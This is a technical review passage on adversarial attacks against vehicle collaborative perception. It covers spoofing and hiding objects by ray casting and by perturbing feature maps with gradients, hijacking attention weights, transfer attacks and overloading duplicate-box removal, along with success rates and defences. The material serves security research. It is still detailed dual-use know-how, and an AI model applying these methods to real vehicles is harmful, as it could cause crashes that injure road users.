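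- **Ghosts combined with a false braking alert.** The sender reports a stationary ghost ahead of the victim and claims an emergency stop. If the victim gives its own sensors and received messages equal weight, the contradiction can push it into a fail-safe mode. The attack can therefore work even if the victim never accepts the ghost as real.
- **Blinding another car's sensors.** An honest car then omits objects it should have reported, and a detection system may classify it as the attacker.

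An attacker can also falsify a whole list at once. The specification requires the sender to report each object's distance from itself, so a false sender position shifts every object by the same amount. A false heading shifts distant objects more than near ones. At 50 m, an error of 2° shifts an object sideways by about 1.7 m.

Most of the defences Ansari and colleagues suggest need either several honest vehicles reporting the same object or several sensors on the victim's own car. But ETSI's rules for busy radio channels reduce repeated reports to save capacity. Repeated reports also make removal fail in the three-vehicle example, so the 0.3% may understate how often removal succeeds in dense traffic.

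Later studies simulated how false object reports affect driving. Gaber and colleagues describe a 2024 framework by Jiahao Zhang, Ines Ben Jemaa and Fawzi Nashashibi that covers six attacks on the positions and speeds in CPMs, with two ways of selecting targets. It combines the attacks with perception fusion, detection and mitigation. An application that assists drivers at junctions uses the fused data and can make a simulated car brake in response to a false object. The reported reactions are limited to junctions.

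In a companion study, *On Enhancing Intersection Applications With Misbehavior Detection and Mitigation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran large simulations of a similar application that calculated collision risks from shared objects. They found that detection and mitigation could filter out malicious data and make the application more robust. In *Assessing Trustworthiness of V2X Messages*, Su, Jin and Song address ghosts that appear in both status messages and CPMs. A receiver that checks one type against the other could be misled if the same sender falsifies both.

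### Ray casting

In early fusion, the attacker has to send a point cloud. Random points in the shape of a car would be easy to reject, because a LiDAR scanner fires its lasers at fixed angles and each pulse normally returns one point, from the first surface it hits. If o is the scanner's position and d the direction of a pulse, the point is

p = o + t·d

where t is the distance to that surface. Ray casting calculates t for an imagined scene. The attacker places a three-dimensional model of a car at the chosen location, works out which pulses would have hit it and replaces their original points with points on the model.

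For example, suppose a scanner 1.8 m above a flat road fires a pulse that hits the ground 40 m ahead. If the back of the ghost car is 25 m ahead, the pulse would have hit it at a height of 1.8 × (1 − 25/40), or about 0.68 m. The attacker replaces the ground point with one at that height and distance, so the angle and the number of points stay the same. The ground behind the ghost also loses its points, as it would behind a real car.

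Removal is harder because the honest vehicles' scans still contain the real car. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the car's points in the attacker's scan with ground points, removal succeeded in only 5.3% of cases. So they covered the car with points from a shape that the detector does not recognise as a vehicle. They found this shape beforehand with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered a box and kept the versions that lowered the detector's confidence most. The search needs the detector's output but not its weights, and spoofing needs no access to the detector.

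This kind of interference is possible because a single detector processes the honest and false points together. In late fusion, the honest vehicles finish detecting objects before the attacker's list arrives.

Strict ray casting, in which every pulse stops at the first surface, succeeded in 70.3% of spoofing cases but only 6.7% of removal cases, even with the special shape. The team then let the simulated pulses pass through the model and chose one of the surfaces each pulse crossed, favouring points close to honest vehicles. This raised the success rate to 83.7% for spoofing and 86.7% for removal. The false scan still has one point per pulse, but some points lie on surfaces a real laser could not have reached.

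An existing defence called CARLO can exploit this flaw. It measures how much of a detected box the laser pulses passed through, since a solid car should block them. It detected 77.7% of the spoofing attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. When the attacker kept the share of penetrating points under 30%, detection fell to 63.8% and false alarms rose to 14.7%, while the attack's success rate dropped by only 5.6%. When there were no penetrating points, CARLO did little better than guessing. It also cannot detect that a car has been removed, because there is no box to check. A defence that looked for impossible points in the raw scan might limit removal more, given how rarely the strict version succeeded.

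### Preparing the data one frame ahead

Zhang and colleagues assume that the scanners produce a new frame every 100 milliseconds and that the vehicles do not scan in step. An attacker who waited for the other vehicles' current scans before changing its own data would send it too late for the victim to use. The attacker therefore uses the previous frame:

1. When frame i − 1 arrives, the attacker locates the target, calculates the false points and records which laser angles they replace.
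2. It predicts where the target will be in frame i. A car travelling at 10 m/s, for instance, will have moved 1 m.
3. When its own scan for frame i is ready, it deletes the points at the recorded angles, moves the false points to the new location and adds them to the scan.

On a computer installed in a car, ray casting took 54 milliseconds on average and choosing the points took less than 3. Both steps happen before the new frame arrives. Only the third step delays the message, by less than a millisecond, so a receiver could not recognise the attack by its timing. With the older data, the final success rates were 86.0% for spoofing and 87.3% for removal, slightly higher than when the attacker used the current frame.

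### Results in simulated traffic

Zhang and colleagues built their dataset of simulated cases, Adv-OPV2V, from OPV2V. It contains 300 spoofing cases and 300 removal cases, each ten frames long. They count only 211 traffic scenarios across their simulated and real data, so some cases probably share a scene and are not fully independent.

| Attack | Success | Average IoU with target | Average confidence |
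|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, spoofing | 98.7% | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Late fusion, removal | 0.3% | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Early fusion, spoofing | 86.0% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Early fusion, removal | 87.3% | 0.07 | 0.03 |

A spoofing attack counted as successful if any detected box overlapped the target location, however slightly. In early fusion, the ghost objects were often poorly placed and had much lower confidence scores than boxes in late fusion. A car that ignores low-confidence detections would therefore react to fewer than the 86.0% of attacks counted as successful. Outside the target area, average precision fell by only about half a percentage point, so a general drop in accuracy would not reveal either attack.

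In early fusion, the attacks succeeded more often when the attacker was close to the target and the honest vehicles were further away. Doubling the distance to an object cuts the number of laser pulses that reach it to roughly a quarter, which leaves the attacker with fewer points to change. A second attacker raised success by about 5%. The attacks also worked on pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians were the easiest to remove because they produce few points and the detector is already less confident about them.

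Zhang and colleagues then added faults that a real system might have, and tested both the early-fusion attacks and their attack on feature maps:

- **Packet loss.** When 10% of the shared data was lost at random, success fell by 10–20%, but it stayed at 60% or more. About half of the larger drop came from the attacker's own messages failing to arrive.
- **Localisation error.** Errors of up to 0.2 m in position and 0.2° in heading had very little effect.
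- **Delay.** Delaying each frame by 100 milliseconds with a probability of one half also had very little effect.

The localisation result does not show whether the attack would still work with large positioning errors. The experiment tested an error of 0.2 m, which can hardly shift a ghost enough to miss its target, and the detectors had been trained with errors of the same size. Satellite positioning between tall buildings can be off by several metres.

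### Replaying drives from Mcity

The team collected real sensor data for a test by driving three Lincoln MKZ cars at Mcity, the University of Michigan's mock town for testing connected and automated vehicles. Each car had a 32-laser LiDAR scanner, a high-precision satellite receiver and a V2X radio. One car served as the attacker, one as the victim and one as an honest collaborator, with one or two ordinary vehicles nearby. The dataset, Adv-MCity, covers four situations: a right turn on green, an unprotected left turn, an unprotected right turn at a T-junction, and a car pulling out of a parking space into traffic. Each situation has one spoofing and one removal scenario.

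The team recorded five seconds of LiDAR, position and network data for each scenario. They then applied the attacks to the recordings and ran Baidu Apollo, an open-source automated driving system, to see how it would react. They tested every scenario with both early fusion, using ray casting, and intermediate fusion, using altered feature maps.

In the right-turn scenario, the attacker was standing on another road more than 30 m from the victim and wanted to stop it from turning. Ray casting could not reliably place an obstacle in front of the victim at that distance, so the attacker instead created a moving ghost whose path crossed the victim's. The ghost appeared in 76% of frames, and Apollo stopped the car to give way. With intermediate fusion, the attacker could place an obstacle right in front of the victim, and it appeared in 92% of frames.

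In the merging scenario, the victim was leaving a parking place while another car approached from behind. The attacker, in a different lane, tried to hide that car. Ray casting removed it from the first 45 frames but failed in the last five, when the car was further from the attacker. By then the victim could not react in time, and Apollo reported a collision. The feature-map attack removed the car from 96% of frames, and the outcome was similar.

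Across all eight scenarios, ray casting succeeded in 87% of frames for spoofing and 79% for removal. The feature-map attack reached 92% for spoofing and 95% for removal. Both attacks produced the intended stop or collision in every scenario.

These results from 2024 show that the attacks can work on noisy data from real scanners, and that Apollo had no safeguard that prevented the outcome. But the team added the false data to recordings, so no moving car acted on it. When Apollo stopped in the replay, the next LiDAR frame still came from the original drive. Five seconds is also too short to tell how long a real car would have waited for a ghost. The team tested two scenarios per situation, all on one test site, so the figures are of little use for estimating how often an attacker would find a suitable opportunity in ordinary traffic.

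In a later study, Zhang, Zhang and Mao, two of whom were on the 2024 team, dismissed early fusion as requiring impractically high bandwidth and focused on feature maps instead. They also added closed-loop simulations, in which a small false shift in a neighbouring car's position made the victim brake on 9 of 12 clear roads.

For late fusion, Liu and colleagues built a larger test from OPV2V, with 347 spoofing and 341 removal cases. The attacker falsifies one to three objects for ten consecutive frames. The study measures whether a defence identifies the attacker, so it gives no new figures for how often a false or missing box changes the victim's merged list. Liu and colleagues also simulated a left turn in which an obstruction hid an oncoming car from the victim. Continuously removing that car from the victim's obstacle data led to a collision, but this setup assumes that the attack on the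 shared data has already succeeded.

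## Altered feature maps

Most research on collaborative perception uses intermediate fusion, in which vehicles share feature maps. Zhang, Zhang and Mao call it the dominant paradigm. Liu, Gao and colleagues wrote in *Towards Vehicle-to-everything Autonomous Driving* (2023) that industry mostly used late fusion, partly because it is easier to build. Attacks on feature maps therefore mostly concern systems in laboratories and on test tracks.

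An insider in such a system falsifies neither boxes nor laser points. They change the numbers that a neural network computes halfway through detection.

### Why false feature values are hard to spot

A feature map holds a list of numbers, often more than a hundred, for each patch of ground. Training shapes these numbers to help the later layers detect objects, and no single number stands for height, distance or anything else a person could measure. A receiver can use a LiDAR point's position to check whether a laser could have produced it, but it has no such check for a feature map.

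A receiver can still reject implausibly large values. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep each altered value within the range they measured in unaltered feature maps. They see no need to keep the change small as well, because the values have no explicit spatial meaning that an anomaly detector could use.

An attacker who edits the feature map directly can also send values that no real scene would produce. Fabricated laser points don't allow this, because the feature extractor turns them into the kind of map that a real scene might produce. Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on their simulated cases. When they fabricated points by ray casting and computed a feature map from them, spoofing succeeded in 36.3% of cases and removal in 3.7%, because the honest vehicles' maps outweighed the false one. When they edited the map directly, spoofing succeeded in 90.0% of cases and removal in 99.3%.

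The numbers in a feature map have no obvious meaning to the attacker either, so the attacker has to calculate which ones to change.

### Projected gradient descent

The attacker wants the perturbation δ that maximises the attack score I(y′) within the constraints C(δ). Trial and error would take far too long because the uncompressed feature maps in *V2V4Real* exceed 6 MB, or about 1.6 million numbers at four bytes each.

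An attacker with a copy of the model can use its gradient instead. The gradient gives, for every number in δ, how much I would rise if that number increased slightly. Software computes all these values in a single backward pass through the network, as in training, but the attacker uses them to adjust the data rather than the model's weights.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats one update:

δ ← Π(δ + η · sign(∇I))

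Here ∇I is the gradient, and sign(∇I) keeps only its direction, +1 or −1 for each number. The step size η sets how far each number moves. The projection Π then moves any number that has left the permitted range back to the edge. The name refers to descent because researchers usually write the goal as a loss to minimise.

Small changes to the numbers in a feature map can have a large combined effect because there are so many numbers. Suppose each number may change by at most 0.1, and raising any one of them by 1 would change I by 0.0001. Changing one number then changes I by only 0.00001, but changing a million numbers, each in the direction that helps the attacker, changes it by 0.1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 10. This estimate is reliable only for small δ, because the gradient changes as δ grows, so attackers normally take several steps and recalculate the gradient after each.

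### Errors everywhere

Tu, Wang and colleagues published the first attack of this kind on shared feature maps in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021). They limited each change to 0.1 and counted any mistake by the victim as a gain, whether a false box or a missed object.

Their main target was V2VNet, an intermediate-fusion detector. With two vehicles sharing data, the attack cut average precision (AP) at an IoU of 0.7 from 82.19 to 7.55. AP under attack was higher in larger groups, at 52.31 with four vehicles and 76.18 with six. The attacker supplies one of two maps in a group of two but only one of six in a group of six, so honest data dilute the false data more as the group grows.

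Tu and colleagues also proposed an online version for moving traffic that takes one gradient step per frame and carries the perturbation over to the next frame. However, their attacker has every vehicle's data for the current frame, which would arrive too late to use in real traffic.

An attack that causes errors everywhere is of limited use for causing a particular accident. Zhang and colleagues reproduced it on their own simulated cases and kept the unrealistic assumption about what the attacker knows. It caused an average of 56.2 false boxes and 3.6 misses per frame, but it produced a box at a chosen location in only 21.7% of the spoofing cases and hid a chosen object in only 14.0% of the removal cases. Many of the false cars stood off the road or faced the wrong way for their lane. A victim that detects dozens of such cars has good reason to discard the shared data and rely on its own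 sensors.

### One target and one step per frame

Zhang and colleagues then designed an attack that affects one chosen place. It works as follows:

1. **Start from fabricated points.** The attacker adds a dense cluster of points, prepared in advance, to their own scan and runs the feature extractor on it. The points never leave the attacker's car, so they don't have to obey the physics of a laser scanner. The resulting change in the feature map is the first version of δ.
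2. **Mask the rest of the map.** Each patch of the feature map corresponds to a known patch of ground. The attacker keeps the part of δ inside a square of 5 m by 5 m around the target and sets everything else to zero.
3. **Take one gradient step.** The objective looks at the candidate boxes that the detector considers and weights each by its IoU with the target. The step raises their confidence for spoofing and lowers it for removal.
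4. **Move and reuse the perturbation.** When the target moves, the attacker shifts δ by the same number of patches and continues from there in the next frame.

The whole calculation took 89 milliseconds on average, 67 of them for the gradient step, so an attacker can prepare each attack one frame ahead, as with ray casting.

The ghosts from this attack overlapped less with the target than ghosts in early fusion did, with an average IoU of 0.46 instead of 0.55. However, the detector gave them higher confidence, averaging 0.71 instead of 0.38.

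Some damage spreads past the mask because the later layers of the network combine neighbouring patches. Outside the target area, AP fell by 2.0 points for spoofing and 3.9 for removal, compared with about half a point in early fusion. These losses are still much smaller than the drop of more than 60 points from the untargeted attack.

The attacker's position also matters much less than it does for ray casting. A feature map has the same number of values for every patch, near or far, and the attack's success hardly depended on the attacker's distance or view.

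Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the attack to find out which ones mattered:

| Version of the attack | Spoofing | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Many gradient steps per frame, no fabricated points | 60.3% | 78.7% |
| One step per frame | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| One step, with fabricated points | 74.7% | 55.0% |
| The same, prepared one frame ahead | 68.0% | 57.7% |
| The same, with δ carried over between frames | 90.0% | 93.0% |

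For spoofing, the fabricated points made the largest difference, probably because the detector has no promising candidate box on an empty stretch of road whose confidence the attacker could raise. For removal, the points made almost no difference. The gain came from carrying δ over from one frame to the next, which in effect spreads many gradient steps across many frames.

The complete removal attack has a success rate of 99.3% in the main results but 93.0% in this comparison, although it should be the same attack in both. The comparison also lists an average IoU of 0.81 for every version of removal, which cannot be right for the complete attack. Removal counts as successful only if no box overlaps the target, so with 93.0% success the average IoU could not exceed 0.07. Both success rates support the conclusion that removal usually works, but how much each component contributes to removal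 is uncertain.

The attack worked about equally well on two other fusion networks, V2VNet and CoBEVT. It had trouble removing objects from a third, FPV-RCNN, which also merges candidate boxes in a second stage. An honest vehicle's box can survive that stage, much as it does in late fusion.

### How attention weights each vehicle's data

Zhang and colleagues' attack treats the fusion step like any other part of the network. In *From Threat to Trust*, Wang, Muller and colleagues (2025) targeted that step directly with an attack called SOMBRA, which exploits the attention that many fusion networks use to weight each vehicle's features.

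For every patch of ground, the network compares the victim's list of numbers, Xᵥ, with the list from each vehicle j, Xⱼ. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the list's length C. The result is a score sⱼ, which is high when the lists are large and similar. The network compares the victim's list with itself in the same way. It then turns the scores into weights:

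αⱼ = e^sⱼ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^s_N)

The N weights add up to 1, and the fused list is the weighted average of all the lists.

Suppose the victim, an honest collaborator and the attacker all have a score of 1, so each has a weight of one third. If the attacker raises their score to 4, the three exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, and the attacker's weight becomes 54.6 / 60.0, or about 0.91. The other two vehicles share the remaining 0.09.

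This changes the fused data even if the attacker's other numbers stay the same. If one number in the list is 2 for both honest vehicles and −1 for the attacker, the fused value with equal weights is (2 + 2 − 1) / 3 = 1. With the new weights, it is about −0.73, so the attacker's value has largely replaced the honest ones.

An attacker can raise a score by about 3 with small changes to each number, because the score is a sum over the whole list. For example, if the victim's list has 384 numbers with an average absolute value of 1.5, the attacker can shift each of their own numbers by 0.1, up where the victim's number is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by 0.1 × 1.5 × 384 / √384, or about 2.9.

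Wang and colleagues derived a general formula for the attacker's weight after their score has risen by Δ:

α = e^Δ / (e^Δ + N − 1)

With Δ = 3 and three vehicles, the formula gives the attacker the weight of 0.91 from the example. With fifty vehicles the weight falls to 0.29, and the attacker needs a Δ of about 6.1 to reach 0.9. Adding honest vehicles gives limited protection, because the attacker can offset a doubling of their number by raising the score by another 0.7. Wang and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound, but it assumes that all vehicles start with roughly equal scores. If the honest vehicles start with lower scores than the attacker, the attacker's weight can exceed that bound.

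### Collaborators the attacker cannot hear

To calculate a gradient, the attacker must run the victim's fusion step on their own computer, which requires the feature maps that the victim will fuse. Earlier attacks assumed that the attacker receives all of these maps, but Wang and colleagues point out that limited radio range makes this doubtful.

An attacker may be unable to receive messages that an honest collaborator sends to the victim. For example, suppose three cars on a straight road each have a radio range of 300 m, with the attacker 200 m behind the victim and the collaborator 200 m ahead of it. The victim receives messages from both cars, but they are 400 m apart and cannot receive each other's. Radio engineers call this the hidden-terminal problem. The attacker may not even know that the collaborator exists. Interference or the attacker's decision to stay at a distance can have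 the same effect.

A perturbation tuned to two feature maps may fail when the victim adds a third, because the honest data pull the fused values back. An attacker can get around this when the victim fuses the maps using attention weights that add up to 1. If the attacker's map has a weight of 0.91, all the other maps share the remaining 0.09, so data from vehicles the attacker has never heard from matter much less.

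SOMBRA's objective therefore has two parts with equal weight. One is the attacker's average attention weight across the map. The other rewards the removal of objects. For each patch x, the network estimates a probability pₓ that nothing is there, and the attacker minimises the sum of

−(1 − pₓ)² · log(pₓ)

This expression, called a focal loss, gives the most weight to places where the network still detects something. A patch to which the network assigns a 90% probability of being empty adds only about 0.001 to the sum, while one with a 10% probability adds about 1.9. The attacker sums over the patches around a car to hide it, or over the whole map to hide every object from the victim. The older objective needs the exact boxes of the objects to be hidden, and it provides no gradient if the attacker's copy of the model doesn't detect the object.

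The attacker starts from the victim's previous feature map, takes ten gradient steps and sends the result. This took about 51 milliseconds per frame on a test vehicle's computer.

### What SOMBRA removed

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on OPV2V, in simulated scenes with two to five connected vehicles. The attacker received data only from the victim. In each frame, they picked a random object as the target. The attack succeeded if no box overlapped that object and the victim reported no more than two false boxes, which is about the number these models produce without an attack.

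SOMBRA was compared with the older objective on four fusion models, whose AP at an IoU of 0.5 was between 91 and 93 without an attack. The table covers targets that the victim's own sensors could detect.

| Fusion model | Target hidden, older objective | Target hidden, SOMBRA | AP under attack, older objective | AP under attack, SOMBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 15.3% | 99.6% | 28 | 90 |
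| CoAlign | 1.1% | 99.1% | 5 | 89 |
| Where2comm | 2.6% | 78.2% | 11 | 20 |
| V2VAM | 99.8% | 97.4% | 1 | 81 |

SOMBRA's success rates were almost the same whether or not the victim could detect the target object on its own. For objects it could not detect, they ranged from 77.8% to 98.8%. This is the most worrying result for road safety, because an ego vehicle that fuses shared data in this way can fail to detect a car that its own scanner has picked up.

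SOMBRA also left the other detections nearly intact on AttFusion and CoAlign. But on Where2comm, AP fell to 20, so the attack mostly removed the target along with many of the other detections.

The comparison makes the older method look weaker than it is. Zhang and colleagues removed 99.3% of their targets when attacking an attention-based model for OPV2V, while the older objective removed 15.3% in Wang and colleagues' tests. Those tests do not appear to have included the mask or the fabricated starting points. The attacker received data only from the victim, targets could be more than 30 m away, and a frame with more than two false boxes counted as a failure even if the target had vanished. Wang and colleagues did give the older method an advantage by supplying the true boxes of its targets. The 15.3% therefore measures one component under stricter rules, and nobody has yet compared the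 two complete attacks under the same conditions.

In a second test, the attacker tried to remove every object at once. SOMBRA left the victim with no detections in 99.95% of frames on AttFusion, 99.8% on CoAlign, 55.2% on Where2comm and 100% on V2VAM. The older objective did so in almost no frames on the first three models, but in 99.95% of frames on V2VAM.

V2VAM is easy to attack because its fusion step also takes the largest value any vehicle sends for each patch and adds it to the result. This helps preserve strong signals from honest vehicles, but it lets through a large false value from a single attacker.

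Wang and colleagues also report a removal rate, but it is flawed because it compares the number of boxes with the number of real objects without checking whether they match. If an attack hides ten real cars and creates ten false ones, the removal rate is zero. For AttFusion, the rate was 3.5% without an attack and 0.15% under the older attack, which suggests that false boxes were offsetting missed objects in the count. The rate is more informative for SOMBRA, which leaves few boxes of any kind.

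### Perturbation size and the effect of attention

SOMBRA's headline claim is a 99% success rate with less than 1% perturbation strength. Wang and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that the 1% is relative to the perturbation earlier methods needed, so it does not mean that the attacker changes feature values by less than 1%. They measure strength by the size of each gradient step, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. Ten such steps could change a feature value by up to 1 if nothing else limited them.

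To measure the effect of the attention term, the team dropped it and repeated the removal of all objects with a step size of 0.25. With five vehicles, the share of frames left with no detected objects fell from nearly 100% to less than 80% on Where2comm. But the removal rate stayed at roughly 97% or higher on all four models, with or without the term. Much of SOMBRA's advantage in small groups of vehicles seems to come from the focal loss.

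The attention term matters more in large groups. In a simulated traffic jam with fifty connected cars at one junction, the attacker's average weight with the term stayed above 0.9 at a step size of 0.1, and above 0.25 at a step size of 0.01. Without the term, the weight fell towards 1/50, or 0.02. SOMBRA removed all objects from every frame on CoAlign and V2VAM. On Where2comm it never removed every object from a frame, but the removal rate reached 71%, compared with 25% without an attack.

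Fifty cars could not realistically share feature maps over current radios, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Intermediate fusion used 16 megabits a second in *V2V4Real*, and at that rate per car, fifty cars would need about 800 megabits a second. The traffic jam is also a single simulated scene, but it shows that, for some models, many honest vehicles would not be enough to dilute the attack.

None of these tests included driving software. The target also changed from frame to frame, so the tests do not show how long SOMBRA could keep one particular car hidden, which would determine whether the victim hits it. The closest evidence comes from the Mcity recordings, in which the earlier feature-map attack kept an approaching car hidden in nearly every frame.

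### Attacking a model the attacker does not have

All these attacks need a copy of the victim's model. An attacker without one can try a transfer attack, computing the perturbation on a different model and hoping that it also works on the victim's. Studies report conflicting results on how well transfer attacks work.

Tu and colleagues found that perturbations barely transferred between models. A perturbation computed on a different model reduced the victim's AP only from 82.19 to 81.31. Two networks can detect the same cars equally well while encoding them in different numbers, so a change that makes one miss a car is close to noise for the other. When the researchers trained the attacker's model to produce feature maps distributed like the victim's, AP fell further, to 72.45, but the attack remained far weaker than with full access to the victim's model.

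Wang and colleagues report nearly the opposite. The table shows how often a perturbation they computed on one model removed every object when the victim used a different model.

| Attacker's model | Victim uses AttFusion | CoAlign | Where2comm | V2VAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 99.95% | 99.85% | 99.66% | 99.71% |
| CoAlign | 99.81% | 99.76% | 99.81% | 99.66% |
| Where2comm | 52.14% | 53.46% | 55.24% | 52.05% |
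| V2VAM | 99.95% | 99.95% | 99.95% | 100.00% |

The success rate depends heavily on the attacker's model and hardly at all on the victim's. An attacker who knew only AttFusion emptied 99.66% of frames on Where2comm, while one with full knowledge of Where2comm emptied only 55.24%. A possible explanation is that Where2comm is no more robust than the other models, but its gradient is a poor guide for PGD. If so, its better results in the earlier tests are weak evidence of its safety.

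Wang and colleagues attribute the high transfer rates to the attention mechanism that the models share. But all four are also public pretrained models from the same software library, and the team tested them on the same simulated dataset. Competing manufacturers would probably train their models separately and on different data. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) examined a different feature-map attack and found that perturbations transferred poorly between models, particularly when the networks that compute the feature maps differed. SOMBRA's transfer results may therefore not hold for models that are less closely related.

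### Vehicles with different sensors and networks

If manufacturers use different feature extractors, the ego vehicle needs an additional network to translate incoming feature maps into its own format. This translation might also disrupt an attack. In *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five such systems and found that some only appeared to be robust.

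In three of the systems, HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, the usual objective for removing objects has a gradient of exactly zero for more than 99% of the numbers in the attacker's message. These systems fuse and score each patch separately, and the objective includes only the candidate boxes that match real objects. PGD therefore alters only a few patches per car, and the neighbouring patches still produce a box for it. With the step sizes from earlier studies, PGD did less damage to HEAL and STAMP than random noise did.

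In the team's own attack, HetPoison, the attacker trains a second neural network in advance, using a substitute for the victim's system and recordings of their own drives. On the road, this network takes in the current feature maps and outputs a complete perturbation in about 2 milliseconds, so the attacker does not have to run a new search for every frame. Because the network processes neighbouring patches together, it also changes the patches that PGD leaves untouched.

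On a version of OPV2V with mixed sensors, HetPoison reduced AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 89.9 to 6.3 on STAMP and from 86.6 to 20.0 on HEAL. An improved form of PGD with 500 gradient calculations per frame reduced AP to 13.6 on STAMP and 27.7 on HEAL, but it took far too long for use in traffic. On the other two systems, GenComm and UniTrans, PGD eventually did more damage than HetPoison, but only after at least 13 times the 100 milliseconds available. Wang and colleagues also report that HetPoison worked on V2X-Real, a dataset recorded on real roads with two vehicles and two roadside units.

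The perturbations in these tests were large. Each number in the feature map could change by up to the magnitude of the victim's own value at that position, or by the average magnitude across the map if that was greater. The main results also assume that the attacker's substitute system is from the same family as the victim's. The attacker's network uses broadcasts from the victim's other collaborators, some of which would be missing in the hidden-terminal setting.

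CodeFilling held up best, with an AP of 70.9 under HetPoison. Its vehicles send references to entries in a shared codebook, a fixed list of feature patterns, so an attacker can only choose patterns already on the list. Even when an attacker could swap entries without any limit on the size of the change, AP fell no lower than 68.6.

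## Attacks on timing, positioning and the radio link

Shared data can endanger a vehicle even if nobody has faked or hidden an object in them. The data may be out of date when the ego vehicle uses them, be placed incorrectly on its map, or never arrive. An insider can delay data most simply by holding back true values, as with the delayed status messages in *VeReMi Extension*. An altered feature map can cause much longer delays by overloading the victim's computer.

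### How duplicate boxes overload a computer

A detector scores several candidate boxes at every patch of ground, so one car usually produces many overlapping boxes. The software discards those with low confidence and passes the rest to non-maximum suppression, the method that late fusion uses to merge object lists. In each round, the software keeps the remaining box with the highest confidence, compares it with all the others and deletes those that overlap it too much.

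If 100 boxes all surround the same car, the first round takes 99 comparisons and deletes all the duplicates. If none of the boxes overlap, the software must compare every pair, which takes 99 + 98 + … + 1 = 4,950 comparisons. Because n separate boxes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the work grows with the square of the number of boxes. 10,000 boxes form about 50 million pairs.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), all of whom had also worked on SOMBRA, built an attack on duplicate removal in *CP-FREEZER*. They chose this step after examining each stage of intermediate fusion. The networks that compute and interpret feature maps do the same amount of work whatever numbers they receive. The work of attention-based fusion grows with the square of the number of vehicles, but an attacker would have to control many cars to exploit this. A single attacker can, however, increase the number of boxes that must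 be checked for duplicates.

The attacker has a copy of the victim's model and changes their own feature map by gradient steps, as in other feature-map attacks. The main term of the objective gives each candidate box a penalty of

max(0, τ − s)

where s is the box's confidence and τ is the threshold below which the detector discards boxes. With τ = 0.2, a box with a confidence of 0.05 adds 0.15, and a box above the threshold adds nothing. The attacker minimises the total, so the search concentrates on boxes that the detector would still discard.

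Two further terms penalise boxes that are longer or wider than about 5 m, or that sit at an implausible height. Smaller boxes overlap less, so more of them survive each round. As published, these terms only count the boxes that break the limits, and a count provides no useful gradient for the optimisation. The attack code may use a smoother version, but if not, these terms would contribute little.

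The attacker has only the victim's previous feature map, so they shift and rotate it to match the victim's movement since then. If each patch is 0.4 m wide, a car at 10 m/s moves 2.5 patches in 100 milliseconds. Without this correction, the attack increased Where2comm's frame time by only 70%, but with it the added time was 48 times the normal frame time. On CoAlign the correction slightly weakened the attack.

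Wang and colleagues report a calculation time of 50 milliseconds "per iteration". This probably covers all ten of the attack's gradient steps, since SOMBRA took 51 milliseconds for ten steps. If each step took 50 milliseconds, the perturbation would arrive several frames late.

### Frame times under attack

The team tested four fusion models on a test vehicle's computer, which had an RTX 2080 Super graphics card. They fed it sensor data and messages from OPV2V, so the test involved neither a radio link nor a moving car. An attack counted as successful if a frame took more than 1.5 seconds, a limit they took from research on time to collision. The last column shows frame times on a much faster card.

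| Fusion model | Normal frame | Frame under attack | Added time ÷ normal time | Frames over 1.5 s | Frame under attack, RTX 4090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion | 0.039 s | 2.98 s | 89 | 99.6% | 1.29 s |
| CoAlign | 0.050 s | 4.08 s | 91 | 100% | 1.73 s |
| Where2comm | 0.051 s | 2.25 s | 47 | 96.9% | 1.04 s |
| V2VAM | 0.042 s | 1.01 s | 23 | 15.3% | 0.48 s |

The paper's headline figures are a slowdown of more than 90-fold, frame times above 3 seconds and 100% success, but only CoAlign meets all three. The other models' delays are still dangerous if the car has no fallback. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 m in the one second V2VAM takes to process a frame, and 57 m in the 4.08 seconds CoAlign takes. On the faster card, only CoAlign regularly exceeded 1.5 seconds, but every model still fell several frames behind.

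The team also tried the attack on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, an embedded computer, and found a similar relative increase in frame time. They do not report the resulting times, but a normal frame took about 0.3 seconds, so increases like those in the table would mean 7 to 28 seconds per frame. The public software was poorly suited to this hardware and was too slow for ten scans a second even without an attack.

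The number of boxes stayed far below 10,000, rising from an average of 19–47 per frame to 340–1,603, depending on the model. By default, the software passes at most 1,000 boxes to duplicate removal, which makes at most 499,500 pairs to compare. For that many pairs, CoAlign's 4 seconds come to about 8 microseconds per pair, which suggests that slow research code causes much of the delay. Comparing many pairs in parallel could be considerably faster, but the published tests vary only the hardware and the settings.

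### Caps, thresholds and deadlines

One remedy is to cap the number of boxes. A cap of 100 would limit the work to 4,950 pairs, about 1% of what a cap of 1,000 allows. However, Wang and colleagues tested caps below 1,000 on the RTX 4090 and found that the attack could still add up to 20 times the normal frame time, or roughly 0.4 seconds. They also warn that a low cap may discard real objects in ordinary traffic, a risk that depends on which boxes the software keeps. The attack stops raising a box's confidence once it passes the threshold, so keeping the boxes with the highest confidence would probably preserve most real cars until the attacker adapted.

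With the confidence threshold raised from 0.2 to 0.35, the attack still made detection tens of times slower, and it worked about equally well at different overlap thresholds. Retraining the models on attacked data reduced the AP of most of them to 0. V2VAM still detected cars after retraining, but the attack added almost 19 times the model's normal frame time.

Defences that inspect finished detections cannot start until the slow step is over. One of them, ROBOSAC, repeats detection with different groups of collaborators to find the dishonest one. It raised AP under attack from 0 to 71–77, but each repetition could also be slow. For AttFusion on the RTX 4090, the added time grew from 81 to 778 times the normal frame time, or about 14 seconds per frame.

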